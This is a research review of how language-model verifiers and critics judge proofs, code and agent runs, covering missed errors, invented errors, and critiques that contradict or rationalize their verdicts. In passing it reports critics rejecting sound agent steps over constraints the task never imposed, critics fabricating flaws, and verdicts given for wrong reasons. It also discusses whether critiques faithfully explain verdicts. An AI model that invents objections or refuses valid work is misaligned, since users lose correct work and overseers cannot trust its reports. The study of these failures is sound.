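Newer models catch far more wrong steps, at least when run several times. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times on each Hard2Verify solution and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it. The pooled runs caught around 90% of wrong steps, but each added run also raised more false flags, as the formulas for repeated review predict. Their own method rewrites the proof as self-contained modules, each stating its premises and conclusion, and then checks each module separately. It caught about as many wrong steps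 with 28% fewer false flags per proof.

Errors are much harder to find in full research papers. Barkallah and colleagues assembled 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that the papers' writers later corrected. After eight runs, GPT-5.4 mini still missed roughly 40% of those errors with either method. It also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error, though some may be real errors nobody had reported.

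### Tool-using agents

The benchmarks described so far cover only mathematics. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs of AI agents that search the web, call software functions or serve customers. Each step was labelled correct, harmful or neutral. Neutral steps were reasonable attempts that achieved little, such as following a valid link to a page that no longer existed. Two annotators judged each run and agreed on 89% of steps. They could see labels suggested by three language models, which might have swayed them. A separate group relabelled 100 runs without these suggestions and agreed with the original labels 84% of the time.

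In results published in March 2026, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning labelled 81.6% of steps correctly and found the first error (or correctly reported none) in 65.8% of runs. GPT-5.2 scored 70.1% and 58.3%. These are plain accuracies, which overstate how well a lenient verifier performs. Fan and colleagues found that the models leaned toward approving steps, as in mathematics, and often labelled neutral steps in particular as correct.

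They also describe models rejecting sound steps because of constraints that the task never imposed, but they don't give a rate. In the function-calling tasks, about three quarters of steps were correct, yet GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning labelled only 64.9% of steps correctly, fewer than if it had approved every step. Even if it mislabelled all the steps that weren't correct, it must also have marked more than a tenth of the correct ones as neutral or harmful.

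Developers can choose whether to reduce missed errors or false alarms. *AndroidFlux (2026)* describes a pipeline for finding the first error in runs of agents that operate phones. The pipeline is designed to produce fewer false labels, even if it misses more errors, because a false label would start later experiments from the wrong point. With Gemini Flash 3.0 in both the detection and checking stages, 90.8% of the steps the pipeline flagged were real first errors. It found 38% to 70% of the errors, depending on which agent produced the run.

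### What counts as a wrong step

Some differences between these benchmarks come from their labelling rules. Suppose a ten-step solution has a mistake in step 4, and steps 5 to 10 follow validly from the false result. One verifier flags only step 4, and another flags steps 4 to 10.

| Labelling rule | Verifier that flags step 4 only | Verifier that flags steps 4–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that rest on an error are wrong (Hard2Verify) | Catches 1 of 7 wrong steps | Catches all 7 |
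| Each step stands on its own | No mistakes | False alarms on 6 of 9 correct steps |
| Only the first error counts (ProcessBench) | Right | Right |

This could make weak verifiers look more lenient than they are. However, Pandit and colleagues state the rule in their prompt, and they also report results for whole solutions, where a single flag anywhere is enough to reject. Llama-3.3-70B raised no flags in 84% of the flawed solutions, and GPT-4.1 raised none in 80%, so the strict rule can't explain their leniency.

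Fan and colleagues use a milder rule, under which steps after an error also count as wrong until the agent corrects it or moves on to something unrelated. They tested the rule by having verifiers choose the best of eight attempts at each task in GAIA, a set of research-style questions. With the rule, the attempts chosen by DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode succeeded 64.2% of the time, compared with 50.9% when it judged each step independently. Without extended reasoning, the same model did slightly better judging steps independently (52.8%) than using the rule (49.1%). The rule seems to help only if the verifier can reliably trace the consequences of an error.

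Omissions are hard to label by step because no written step contains them. If a proof never covers one of its cases, Hard2Verify's annotators mark the last step as wrong. A verifier that objects earlier, where the proof divides into cases, has found the real fault, but the benchmark counts the objection as a false alarm. It also counts a missed error unless the verifier flags the last step too.

Graders also differ over how much a proof must spell out. *Not All Proofs Are Equal (2026)* reports a manual check of 17 solutions on which the verifiers gpt-oss-120B and GPT-5.4 disagreed. GPT-5.4 was right on 13 of them. In ten of those 13, gpt-oss-120B had accepted a solution that left out an important reasoning step, though most of the ten took an approach that could probably have led to a full proof. A grader who gives credit for a promising approach might have passed many of these ten.

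The choice of labeller can change the conclusion, as a study without human labels illustrates. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to criticise each step of its own solutions as it wrote them, and used GPT-5-mini to supply the reference labels. After initial training on example critiques, the model flagged 11% of steps when about 20% were wrong, and caught 31% of the wrong ones. After Xu and colleagues added a reward for judging the final answer correctly, it flagged 23% of steps when 19% were wrong, and caught 57% of the wrong ones.

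Although the totals nearly match, the flags are often on different steps. Xu and colleagues' counts show that about half of the later flags fell on steps that GPT-5-mini had labelled correct, and the false-alarm rate had risen from 6% to 15%. They also used Claude Opus 4.7 to relabel one set of solutions to AIME competition problems. It marked 10% of the steps as wrong, compared with GPT-5-mini's 19%. If the first version's solutions contained errors at about Claude's rate, flagging 11% of steps would have been close to the right number, and much of its apparent leniency would be due to GPT-5-mini marking too many steps as wrong. Even then, the first version could have flagged correct steps and missed incorrect ones.

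### Right verdict, wrong place

With the every-step prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 143 of the 158 flawed solutions in Hard2Verify, but the first step it flagged was the first real error in only 81 of them. GPT-5 rejected 148 and flagged the right step first in 107. Some of these mismatches may reflect disagreement over which step an omission belongs to. Even so, rejection rates overstate how often verifiers find the actual error.

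Barkallah and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right location is only a proxy for identifying the error, and they built a small test that checks the verifier's stated objection. It contains 16 AI-written research proofs, 13 of them flawed, with 24 errors that mathematicians described in referee reports. A verifier gets credit only if its objection matches one of those descriptions. In a single run, GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors, and 76% of its objections matched a referee's. GPT-5.5 also judged which objections matched, and the percentages are rough because there were so few proofs.

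The larger benchmarks score only verdicts, although Pandit and colleagues' annotators did record why they rejected steps.

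## What reading the critiques shows about invented errors and right verdicts for wrong reasons

Detecting invented errors requires comparing a verifier's critique with the work it judged. Researchers have rarely done this at scale for step verifiers in mathematics. The larger studies looked at models that review code, compare two answers or search for security flaws, so their rates of invented errors may not apply to these verifiers.

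### More bugs caught, more bugs invented

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that reviews code written by ChatGPT. A CriticGPT critique quotes passages of the code and comments on each. To get code with known bugs, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers, describe each one, and confirm that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. Contractors then compared four critiques of the same code, without knowing who or what had written them, and rated each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the known bug and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks.

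CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code unaided, although the contractors took a median of about 50 minutes per example. But critiques by models contained far more invented bugs and nitpicks than critiques by people. Training lowered the rate compared with prompted ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues call the remaining rate "still quite high". Some contractors edited CriticGPT's drafts, often by deleting comments. Their critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs.

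The critics that caught the most bugs also tended to invent the most. Length is part of the reason, since every extra comment is another chance to hit the real bug and another chance to be wrong. McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure that controls this directly. It samples 28 critiques of the same code and keeps the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda n$$

where r is a trained model's estimate of how highly contractors would rate the critique, n is the number of passages it comments on, and λ sets how much length counts. Suppose a critique with two comments has r = 1.0 and one with five comments has r = 0.6. With λ = 0.1 the short one wins by 1.2 to 1.1, and with λ = 0.2 the long one wins by 1.6 to 1.4. A higher λ therefore catches more bugs and lets through more spurious complaints. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would be best for producing training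 data. The trade-off does not rule out progress on both counts, though. On naturally occurring bugs, CriticGPT without the search procedure was both more precise and more thorough than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

CriticGPT also reviewed mostly non-code answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, people who reread the answer with the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second contractors who saw no critique lowered the rating that much only 6% of the time. The critic had evidently found real faults that people had missed, although the critique may have swayed some reviewers. The other 76% of its reports were either wrong or too minor to matter much, and the published figures don't separate the two.

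### The right step, the wrong mistake

A critic can match an expert's label without understanding the error. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, read critiques that had picked the same step humans marked as wrong. In a problem about counting handshakes, the critic rejected the marked step but misunderstood the graph theory idea the problem depended on. Its corrected solution gave 22 handshakes instead of 12. In a geometry problem, the critic made conflicting comments on the marked step and never identified how the solution had misused Pythagoras' theorem. In a third case, it objected to the marked step in summing a geometric series but then got the sum wrong.

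Tang and colleagues therefore require a critic to correct the solution and reach the right answer, as well as locate the mistake. They also accept a location one step before or after the marked step, because experts could reasonably place some mistakes in either of two neighbouring steps.

Scores fall sharply on hard problems under Tang and colleagues' rules, where o1-mini's balanced F1 was 88 on grade-school problems and 39 on Omni-MATH. Under the original ProcessBench rules, it works out at about 93 and 82 from Zheng and colleagues' published accuracies. Misdiagnosis can't account for the whole drop, since a critic may understand a mistake and still be unable to finish an olympiad problem. The new rule can also pass a wrong critique, because a capable model can write a false objection, ignore it and solve the problem correctly from scratch. A valid correction shows that the model can solve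 the problem, which makes a sound diagnosis more likely but doesn't establish it.

When generating training examples, Tang and colleagues gave the critic a correct reference solution. Some critiques approved every intermediate step, then abruptly declared the last one wrong because the solution's final answer differed from the reference. The verdict on the solution was right, but the critique contained no reason for it beyond the mismatch.

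Critiques of code can be partly right in the same way. In one transcript from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a program printed 4 for the input 0, where the correct output was 1. The critic correctly gave that input as a counterexample but falsely said that the program printed 0.

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) gives a more serious example from security. A model correctly reported that a C function used memory after releasing it, but blamed a helper function for the release because an outdated comment said the helper removed the entry. The helper only took the entry out of an index, and the C function itself released the memory a few lines later. A developer who trusted the explanation could easily repair the wrong line.

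### Comparing a judge's reasons with people's

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), led by the Qwen team at Alibaba, turns this kind of comparison into a score called rationale consistency. Its judges choose the better of two answers to general, coding, scientific or multilingual requests, so they are not step verifiers.

The human side of the comparison comes from a dataset in which annotators explained their preferences. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate, specific points and dropped vague remarks. The benchmark contains 1,000 comparisons with three to seven points each. The judge lists a fixed number of its own reasons, for instance five, and then gives its preference. A second language model scores how fully the judge's reason j covers the human point i, from 0 to 1. If $s_{ij}$ is that score and $H_k$ is the set of human points for comparison k,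 then

$$S_k = \max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j) \in \pi} s_{ij}, \qquad \text{rationale consistency} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S_k}{|H_k|}$$

Here π pairs human points with the judge's reasons, using each at most once. This stops a judge from scoring several times with one broad reason. If "B follows the instructions better" earned 0.25 against each of three human points, it would add 0.25 to the total, not 0.75.

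In Wang and colleagues' worked example, a user asks for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. People preferred answer B and made four points: A left out the product's name, used hashtags and broke the limit, while B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 chose B and covered three of the four points, for a score of 0.75. The smaller o3-mini also chose B, but it cited emojis, layout and a heading in B that described the advertisements as under 100 characters. It didn't check the length, and it scored zero.

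The pattern held across the benchmark. The two models picked the preferred answer about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash differed in a similar way. The best of the 19 models tested scored only around 0.4. The differences between models look fairly stable, since replacing the model that does the matching barely changed the scores, and rankings were similar on a creative-writing set with different annotators.

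A score of 0.4 is harder to interpret. The measure is the share of human points that the judge recovers, so missing a point lowers the score but inventing one doesn't. On a three-point comparison, a judge can get full marks by listing all three human points along with two imaginary faults, while a judge that gives five true reasons not among the human points gets zero. Even o3-mini's remark about the heading was true, though shallow. A second person would probably miss some of the first person's points too, so 1.0 isn't a realistic ceiling.

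Wang and colleagues describe judges that give the right verdict for the wrong reason as showing "deceptive alignment". Elsewhere in AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that behaves as its trainers want so that they won't change its different, hidden goals. Nothing in these experiments tests for hidden goals. (The same work also uses rationale consistency as a training reward.)

### Objections to correct work

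Correct solutions allow a cleaner test, because any specific mistake that a critic reports in one must be invented. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, each critic agreed or disagreed with an answer from a second copy of the same model. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The published table gives false objections as a share of all answers, but the figures below give them as a share of correct answers, and missed errors as a share of wrong answers.

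| Critic | Task | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grid puzzles | 1.3% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Grid puzzles | 2.8% | 51% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Programming | 4.4% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Programming | 4.7% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 16.4% | 37% |

Every critic accepted wrong answers much more often than it rejected correct ones. The two lowest rates of false objections come from one Gemini critique and two Claude critiques, too few to tell the two models apart. On programming, where each figure comes from nearly 1,000 answers, the smaller Qwen model objected to correct answers about three and a half times as often as the larger one. The true number of invented errors is probably higher for all five critics, since these figures leave out errors invented in critiques of wrong answers.

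False objections to code were usually based on a faulty trace, a written record of how the program's variables change as it runs. In one problem, Qwen3.5-122B's trace left out the line that reduces a counter at the end of each loop. Without that line, the counter never fell far enough to trigger the main calculation, so the model concluded that the program would print −1. The program prints 3, which is correct. When the copy of the model that had written the program pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated its trace. Claude Opus classified the transcripts and attributed 65–85% of the false objections to code to wrong traces, but no person checked its classification.

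The researchers suggest that fabrications are more common in code because a false trace looks convincing to anyone who isn't running the program, while a false rule for a puzzle soon contradicts the examples. That is plausible, but different models did the two tasks, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the task from that of the model. If the researchers are right, long mathematical calculations should carry a similar risk, since a reader can easily overlook a dropped term.

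A judge's instructions may also encourage it to invent errors. One judge in these debates rejected a correct program that both debaters had agreed on, claiming that a line would overwrite the end of a list, though the line just above it prevents that. The judge's prompt had told it to verify the program independently and to produce an input that made the program fail before rejecting it. Removing these and other sceptical instructions made the same judge more accurate when it worked without a critic, but made a judge from another model family less accurate, partly because of badly formatted verdicts. The researchers didn't count invented bugs under each prompt, so the link between the instructions and the invented bugs is only a reasonable guess.

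### Do right verdicts come with better reasons?

Hu and colleagues tested this with six models that looked for memory and resource-handling flaws in C and C++ code. Each model recorded its explanation in a fixed format, listing the relevant variables and operations, how the state of each resource changed, which types of flaw it found, and its verdict. A mostly rule-based checker then tested whether each record was consistent with the source code and with itself. The table shows how often the checker found each kind of problem.

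| Problem in the explanation | Behind right verdicts | Behind wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Variables or operations missing or nonexistent | 51% | 48% |
| Reference to an undeclared execution path | 23% | 22% |
| Gaps in the trace | 31% | 31% |
| Wrong change of state | 39% | 39% |
| Verdict or reported flaw not supported by the record | 64% | 59% |

Critiques with correct verdicts did not have better explanations than those with wrong verdicts. Some of these problems are omissions, so an explanation could fail a check even if everything in it was true.

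The result may also depend on the models' accuracy. In a separate sample that two security experts read by hand, half the functions were vulnerable, and four models got between 46% and 60% of verdicts right. If accuracy was similarly low in the larger test, many right verdicts were lucky guesses, and their explanations should be about as bad as those for wrong verdicts. GPT-5 labels steps far more accurately on Hard2Verify, so fewer of its right verdicts should be lucky, and the critiques behind its right and wrong verdicts could differ much more.

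The paired functions provide stronger evidence of careless reasoning. Hu and colleagues gave the models vulnerable functions and their repaired versions. In 32% of 777 pairs, the explanations of both versions failed exactly the same checks. The models seem to have reacted to features the two versions shared rather than to the flaw.

Hu and colleagues also say that about 60% of the correct verdicts in the hand-read sample came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. Their detailed results support a narrower claim. Claude Sonnet 5 cited outside facts, such as known security bugs, in 44% of its responses, and 61% of those claims were wrong. The other three models rarely cited outside facts. Across the four models, 19–34% of responses relied on claims that nobody could verify from the code provided.

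*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, by another Alibaba team (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found that models reached right answers through flawed reasoning far more often when choosing the better of two answers than when solving mathematics problems. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, models very rarely reached a right answer by invalid reasoning. In the judging task, flawed critiques accompanied 26% of the correct choices by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% of those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% of those by a 7-billion-parameter model trained for judging. The team attributes the difference to how much easier it is to guess between two options.

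This explanation is probably incomplete. Omni-MATH answers are also hard to guess, yet in ProcessBench about half of the Omni-MATH solutions that reached the right answer contained a faulty step. Those solutions came from older models working on harder problems, so the mismatch may be rare on MATH-500 because current models solve that set easily. The comparison also used two different tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked whether the mathematics solutions were valid, but for the choices it checked whether the critique made the same main points as a human's, so a true critique with a different emphasis could count as flawed.

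The team relied on similarity to human critiques because models judged critiques more accurately that way. On 49 critiques with human labels, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 73% correctly when asked directly whether the critique was sound, and 92% when it compared the main points with a human critique. For GPT-5 mini the figures were 49% and 86%. Without a human critique for comparison, a model's opinion of another model's critique may be worth little. In one of Hu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 audited a sound explanation and invented an error, objecting to a "hallucinated" change of state that the explanation didn't contain.

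Step verification shares features with both tasks. It checks mathematics, which leaves less room for differences of emphasis, but each step verdict has only two options, like a choice between two answers.

### Four kinds of invented error

Invented errors can arise in several ways. The objections below are made-up examples, and all concern correct work on the equation 5(x − 2) = 2x + 8.

| Kind | Objection | Why it is false |
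|---|---|---|
| Misreading the step | "This subtracts 2x from the left side only." | The step subtracts it from both sides. |
| Recomputing wrongly | "8 + 10 is 16, so 3x = 18 is wrong." | 8 + 10 is 18. |
| Rejecting a valid alternative method | "Dividing by 5 before expanding the brackets is not allowed." | Dividing both sides by 5 is valid. |
| Demanding needless detail | "The step is invalid because it does not prove that adding 10 to both sides preserves equality." | The solution can take this rule for granted. |

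A critic can **misread** an answer even when its own working is correct. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Claude Opus 4.6 was checking an answer to a grid puzzle and correctly worked out one row, which matched the row in the answer. It then misread a 6 in the answer as a 7 and rejected the answer. It kept to this objection even after the copy of the model that had written the answer quoted the row.

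**Recomputing wrongly** means that the critic reads the step correctly but makes a mistake in its own check, then attributes the difference to an error in the solution. This category includes arithmetic slips and the faulty code trace.

Clear published cases of critics rejecting a valid alternative method are scarcer, though researchers plainly expect them. The debate prompts include an instruction to agree with a reasonable solution even if the critic would have solved the problem differently. Tang and colleagues include training examples in which the solution and the reference are different but both correct, which should discourage a critic from treating every departure from the reference as an error. Fan and colleagues' agent critics made a related mistake when they rejected sound steps for breaking constraints that were not in the task.

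**Demanding needless detail** is close to what McAleese and colleagues' contractors called nitpicking. A nitpick can be true, and it becomes an invented error only when the critic presents it as a mistake. Qwen3-8B did this when it rejected a correct area calculation over which side of the rectangle was the length. The distinction is less clear in proofs, where the missing detail may be essential to the argument.

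Software can catch many misreadings and wrong recalculations by comparing quotations with the original, repeating the arithmetic or running the program. Judging an unfamiliar method takes someone who understands the mathematics. Whether a step needs more detail depends on the standard the solution is supposed to meet, so two careful readers may disagree about whether the critic invented an error.

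## What transcript checks show about verdicts that contradict the critique

A reader can spot a verdict that contradicts its critique without checking the solution, but nobody appears to have published a contradiction rate for mathematics step verifiers. The available measurements come from models that review code, check facts or compare two answers, so the rate for step verifiers may be higher or lower.

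### Labels written before the reasoning

A language model can't go back to change an earlier word, so if it gives its verdict first and then reaches a different conclusion while explaining, the old verdict stays. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether programs met their written requirements and had them answer yes or no before explaining. GPT-4o then checked whether each explanation supported its verdict.

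| Model | Contradictions found | Rejected, but the text is favourable | Accepted, but the text names faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61 | 93% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 27% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 147 | 12% | 88% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 158 | 28% | 72% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's contradictions were more evenly split. Jin and Chen report only counts, but each model judged about 1,400 programs under two prompts that asked for explanations, so the counts in the table are roughly 2% to 6% of judgments. The share of explained judgments could be higher, because one of the prompts asked for an explanation only after a "no". GPT-4o also checked its own explanations, which may have lowered its count.

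These contradictions are consistent with the model giving a label early and being unable to revise it, but Jin and Chen didn't test the opposite order. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested both orders with judges that check medical and scientific answers against a list of criteria. According to a larger model that audited the output, critiques and verdicts were more consistent in seven of eight settings when the verdict came first. A model that has already given a label may write its critique to defend that label, which would remove contradictions but produce rationalizations.

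Contradictions also occur when the label comes last. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) trained models on GPT-4o critiques that ended in "right" or "wrong". One question asked for the flaw in an argument about random points on a high-dimensional sphere. The solution gave the flaw as a biased way of choosing the points. GPT-4o wrote that this was "on the right track", made the same point itself, and concluded "wrong". Its only criticism was that the explanation could be clearer, so it may have applied a stricter standard to the label than to the text. Wang and colleagues read 50 of these critiques and found inaccuracies in about 20%, but they didn't count contradictions separately.

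### Step labels that don't match the overall verdict

A verifier that labels each step and then the whole solution can contradict itself, as did the critics that approved every step but rejected the final answer because it differed from a reference solution. Tang and colleagues filtered out such critiques by having the critic write a corrected solution and keeping the critique only if a second check found no errors in the correction. In a test with 10,000 training examples, leaving out this filter lowered the trained critic's score for locating errors from 40.2 to 37.2. The filter also removes other bad critiques, so contradictions may explain only part of the difference.

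A verifier's instructions can cause its verdict to contradict its critique. The step verifier in *PRISM* (2026) gives each step +1, 0 or −1, with 0 for a step that is correct but trivial. The whole solution gets +1 only if every step and a final check of the answer get +1. A verifier that follows both rules therefore cannot give +1 to a correct solution that contains a trivial step.

Small models may also be less consistent when they judge many things at once. Zhang and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter judge was much less consistent when it gave verdicts on all the criteria in one response than when it judged each criterion separately. The results for a 20-billion-parameter judge were mixed. Step verifiers often write all their step critiques in one response, so small ones could have the same problem, but that is an inference from a different task.

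### Scores, conventions and parsing

A solution's score can contradict the critique even when every step label agrees with the critique. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps are correct. If each of ten steps has a probability of 0.9, the verifier labels all ten correct, but the solution scores only 0.35, so a cutoff of 0.5 would reject it. This example follows from the formula, and nobody seems to have measured how often such contradictions happen.

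Label conventions are probably another cause, though there are no published counts. In Yang and colleagues' format, −1 means "incorrect" when it labels a step but "no error" when it is the final entry. Pandit and colleagues also use −1 for "no error", while in *PRISM* it is the worst score. A model could easily approve a solution in its critique and then write the number that means the opposite. Some of these slips can be detected in Tang and colleagues' format, which requires both a verdict on the solution (1 or 0) and the number of the first wrong step. For example, an output of 0 and −1 is contradictory because it means that the solution is wrong but has no wrong step.

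Faults in extracting the verdict are better documented. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, tested twelve judges that compare two answers. Only 76.9% of the outputs followed the requested format exactly, but a more flexible program recovered 90.5% of the expected verdicts. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) describes judges that keep the same judgment when the prompt changes but fail to return it in the required format. A simple comparison would count this as a changed verdict. Some outputs contain no readable verdict. Software can also reverse a verdict, for example by searching for the word "correct" and finding it inside "incorrect".

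### Step–verdict alignment

Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, propose a way to measure contradiction automatically. Their judges break a text into claims, check each claim against a document, and then give a verdict. Step–verdict alignment compares the conclusions reached along the way with that verdict:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\text{number of steps whose conclusion supports the verdict}}{\text{number of steps that reach a conclusion}}$$

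The "steps" here are parts of the judge's own analysis, and only those that reach a conclusion count. Qi and colleagues classify the conclusions using either a list of key phrases, such as "supported" and "no evidence", or a small language model trained to tell whether one statement implies or contradicts another.

Suppose a critique of the sample solution to 5(x − 2) = 2x + 8 has six passages. Two restate the problem, and the other four conclude that steps 1, 2 and 4 are correct and step 3 is wrong.

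| Verdict on the whole solution | Alignment | Does the verdict follow from the critique? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3/4 = 0.75 | No, because the critique found an error |
| Incorrect | 1/4 = 0.25 | Yes, because one error is enough |

The contradictory verdict gets the higher score because alignment treats the conclusions as votes, even though a single wrong step is enough to reject a solution. Qi and colleagues' illustration has the same problem. A judge finds that a résumé supports two claims about a job candidate but not a third, and answers "no" because its instructions require that answer if any claim is unsupported. Qi and colleagues give the alignment as 2/3 and treat it as a sign of moderate doubt. Their formula actually gives 1/3, even though the judge followed its instructions.

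The verifier should reject a whole solution if and only if it judged at least one step wrong, and checking this rule works better than measuring alignment across the solution. Alignment makes more sense within the critique of a single step. If four of five remarks about step 3 say that the sign is wrong, and the verifier still labels the step correct, the alignment is 1/5, and the low score correctly indicates a contradiction.

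### How well alignment predicts wrong verdicts

Qi and colleagues tested whether their signals could separate right verdicts from wrong ones. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The VERDI score combines alignment with six other features, including the number of negative words and how much of the quoted evidence appears in the source. The table shows results with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

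| Signal | News summaries | Wikipedia claims | Biomedical claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict word | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Length of the analysis | 0.56 | 0.57 | – |
| Agreement among five sampled analyses | 0.65 | 0.58 | – |
| VERDI (seven features combined) | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

The verdict word's probability was nearly useless because it was almost always above 0.999. Sampling five analyses takes five times as much compute, and Qi and colleagues ran it on only 500 examples from each set. On the same 500 summaries, VERDI led only slightly, by 0.67 to 0.65.

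Alignment accounts for only part of these results. On the Wikipedia claims, alignment alone scored 0.53, barely above chance, while counting negative words scored 0.72. On the news summaries, Qi and colleagues report 0.68 for alignment in one comparison and 0.56 in another. Adding alignment to features such as length and word counts raised their combined score from 0.69 to 0.75 on the Wikipedia claims and from 0.63 to 0.65 on the summaries.

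Alignment worked better on some of the company data that Qi and colleagues used, where judges checked generated text about job candidates. When the judges verified facts against a résumé, alignment averaged 0.93 for right verdicts and 0.69 for wrong ones. But the scores depended heavily on the method of classifying conclusions. On a test of whether the listed skills were relevant to the job, alignment was 0.53 with key phrases and 0.89 with the small language model.

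Qi and colleagues also say that low alignment identified 43% of the wrong verdicts on the Wikipedia claims. Since alignment alone did little better than chance there, many right verdicts probably had low alignment too. In 59% of the wrong verdicts, alignment was at least 0.8, so the analysis mostly agreed with the wrong answer. (The two groups overlap slightly.) All of these judges compared text with a source document, and the method has not been tested on step verifiers.

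### Most wrong verdicts come with matching critiques

Mikhailov and colleagues' results suggest that outright contradictions are rare among judges that compare two answers. The researchers used a program to predict each judge's preference from its explanation alone. Across the twelve judges, the predictions matched the actual verdicts 60% to 87% of the time. But they matched only 83% of the time even for explanations and verdicts written by people, so many of the apparent contradictions were probably the program's errors.

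People then read 390 of the judges' explanations without seeing the question or the answers. When a judge's verdict was wrong, meaning that it differed from a human annotator's preference, the readers inferred the same wrong verdict from 87% of the explanations and the right verdict from 2%. Most of the rest were unclear. The program had inferred the right verdict from 14% of the same explanations, so it made contradictions look much more common than they were.

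In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues likewise found that wrong choices almost always came with wrong critiques. If step verifiers behave similarly, a search for contradictions between critique and verdict will miss most wrong verdicts.

### Self-critique in *Critique Fine-Tuning*

The appendix to *Critique Fine-Tuning* describes what happened when a trained model criticised its own solutions and tried again if it found errors. It lists four problems:

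- The model applied inconsistent standards, missing some errors and rejecting some correct solutions.
- More random sampling made the results less stable.
- New attempts often failed to fix the error or introduced another one.
- The extra rounds took more computation for little gain.

"Inconsistent" here means too lenient in one case and too harsh in another, which is different from a critique that contradicts its verdict. Both examples in the appendix use the same problem, which asks how many ways someone can choose one bowl and one glass from four bowls and four glasses in matching sets of colours. One solution claims that the colours must match and that there is only one pairing. The critique agrees and concludes "correct", so it is consistent with its verdict, but both are wrong because the problem itself gives a blue bowl with a yellow glass as a possible pairing.

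The other solution correctly calculates 4 × 4 = 16. The critique accepts this calculation, which contradicts its verdict that the solution is wrong. The only objection supporting that verdict is that the solution assumes the colours must match, which the solution never does.

Self-critique also did not improve accuracy. On MATH, with little sampling randomness, the model solved 78.8% of problems directly, 77.2% when it added a critique in the same response, and 77.9% when it wrote the critique separately. Wang, Yue and Chen argue that randomness builds up over repeated attempts. Their MATH results don't support this, because more randomness lowered all three scores by similar amounts (3.6, 3.7 and 3.3 points).

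### Which half is right?

When a verdict contradicts its critique, at least one of them is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Two critiques of step 3 in the sample solution illustrate this. That step moved −10 across the equals sign without changing its sign.

| Critique | Label | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Adding 10 to both sides gives 3x = 18, so −2 cannot be right." | Correct | The label |
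| "8 − 10 is −2, so this step is fine." | Incorrect | The text |

Automatically changing each verdict to match its critique would correct the first verdict but make the second one wrong, so it is safer to check the step again.

Jin and Chen used outside evidence to decide whether a rejection was justified. When a model rejected a program and proposed a repair, they ran both versions on a set of tests and generally overturned the rejection if the original passed. On the largest of their three benchmarks, this cut the average share of correct programs rejected from 69% to 29%. Part of that drop resulted from the choice of tests, which included the benchmark's own tests that correct programs should pass by design.

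A critique that agrees with its verdict may still be a rationalization. Detecting this requires an intervention, such as forcing the verifier to start from a different verdict and checking whether its critiques support that one just as readily.

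## What interventions show about whether critiques explain verdicts

Even interventions give only indirect evidence of whether a critique is faithful. *SIFT* (2026) treats faithfulness as a property that researchers cannot observe directly and can only approximate, for example by planting a decisive cue and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

### Five ways to intervene

The table applies the main tests to a critique that correctly rejects step 3.

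| Test | What the researcher does | Result suggesting that the critique didn't matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the critique short | Stops it after a few words and asks for the verdict | The verdict is the same |
| Insert a mistake | Changes "3x = 18" to "3x = −2" and lets the verifier finish | It still rejects the step |
| Force a verdict | Writes "correct" first and asks for the reasons | The critique defends the step |
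| Add an irrelevant cue | Says that a professor wrote the solution | The verdict changes, and the critique doesn't mention the professor |
| Read internal activity | Predicts the verdict before the critique begins | The prediction is nearly always right |

Each result also has an explanation that doesn't require the critiques to be unfaithful. A verifier may detect an obvious sign error without a written critique, and it may disregard an inserted mistake because it detects that the line is wrong.

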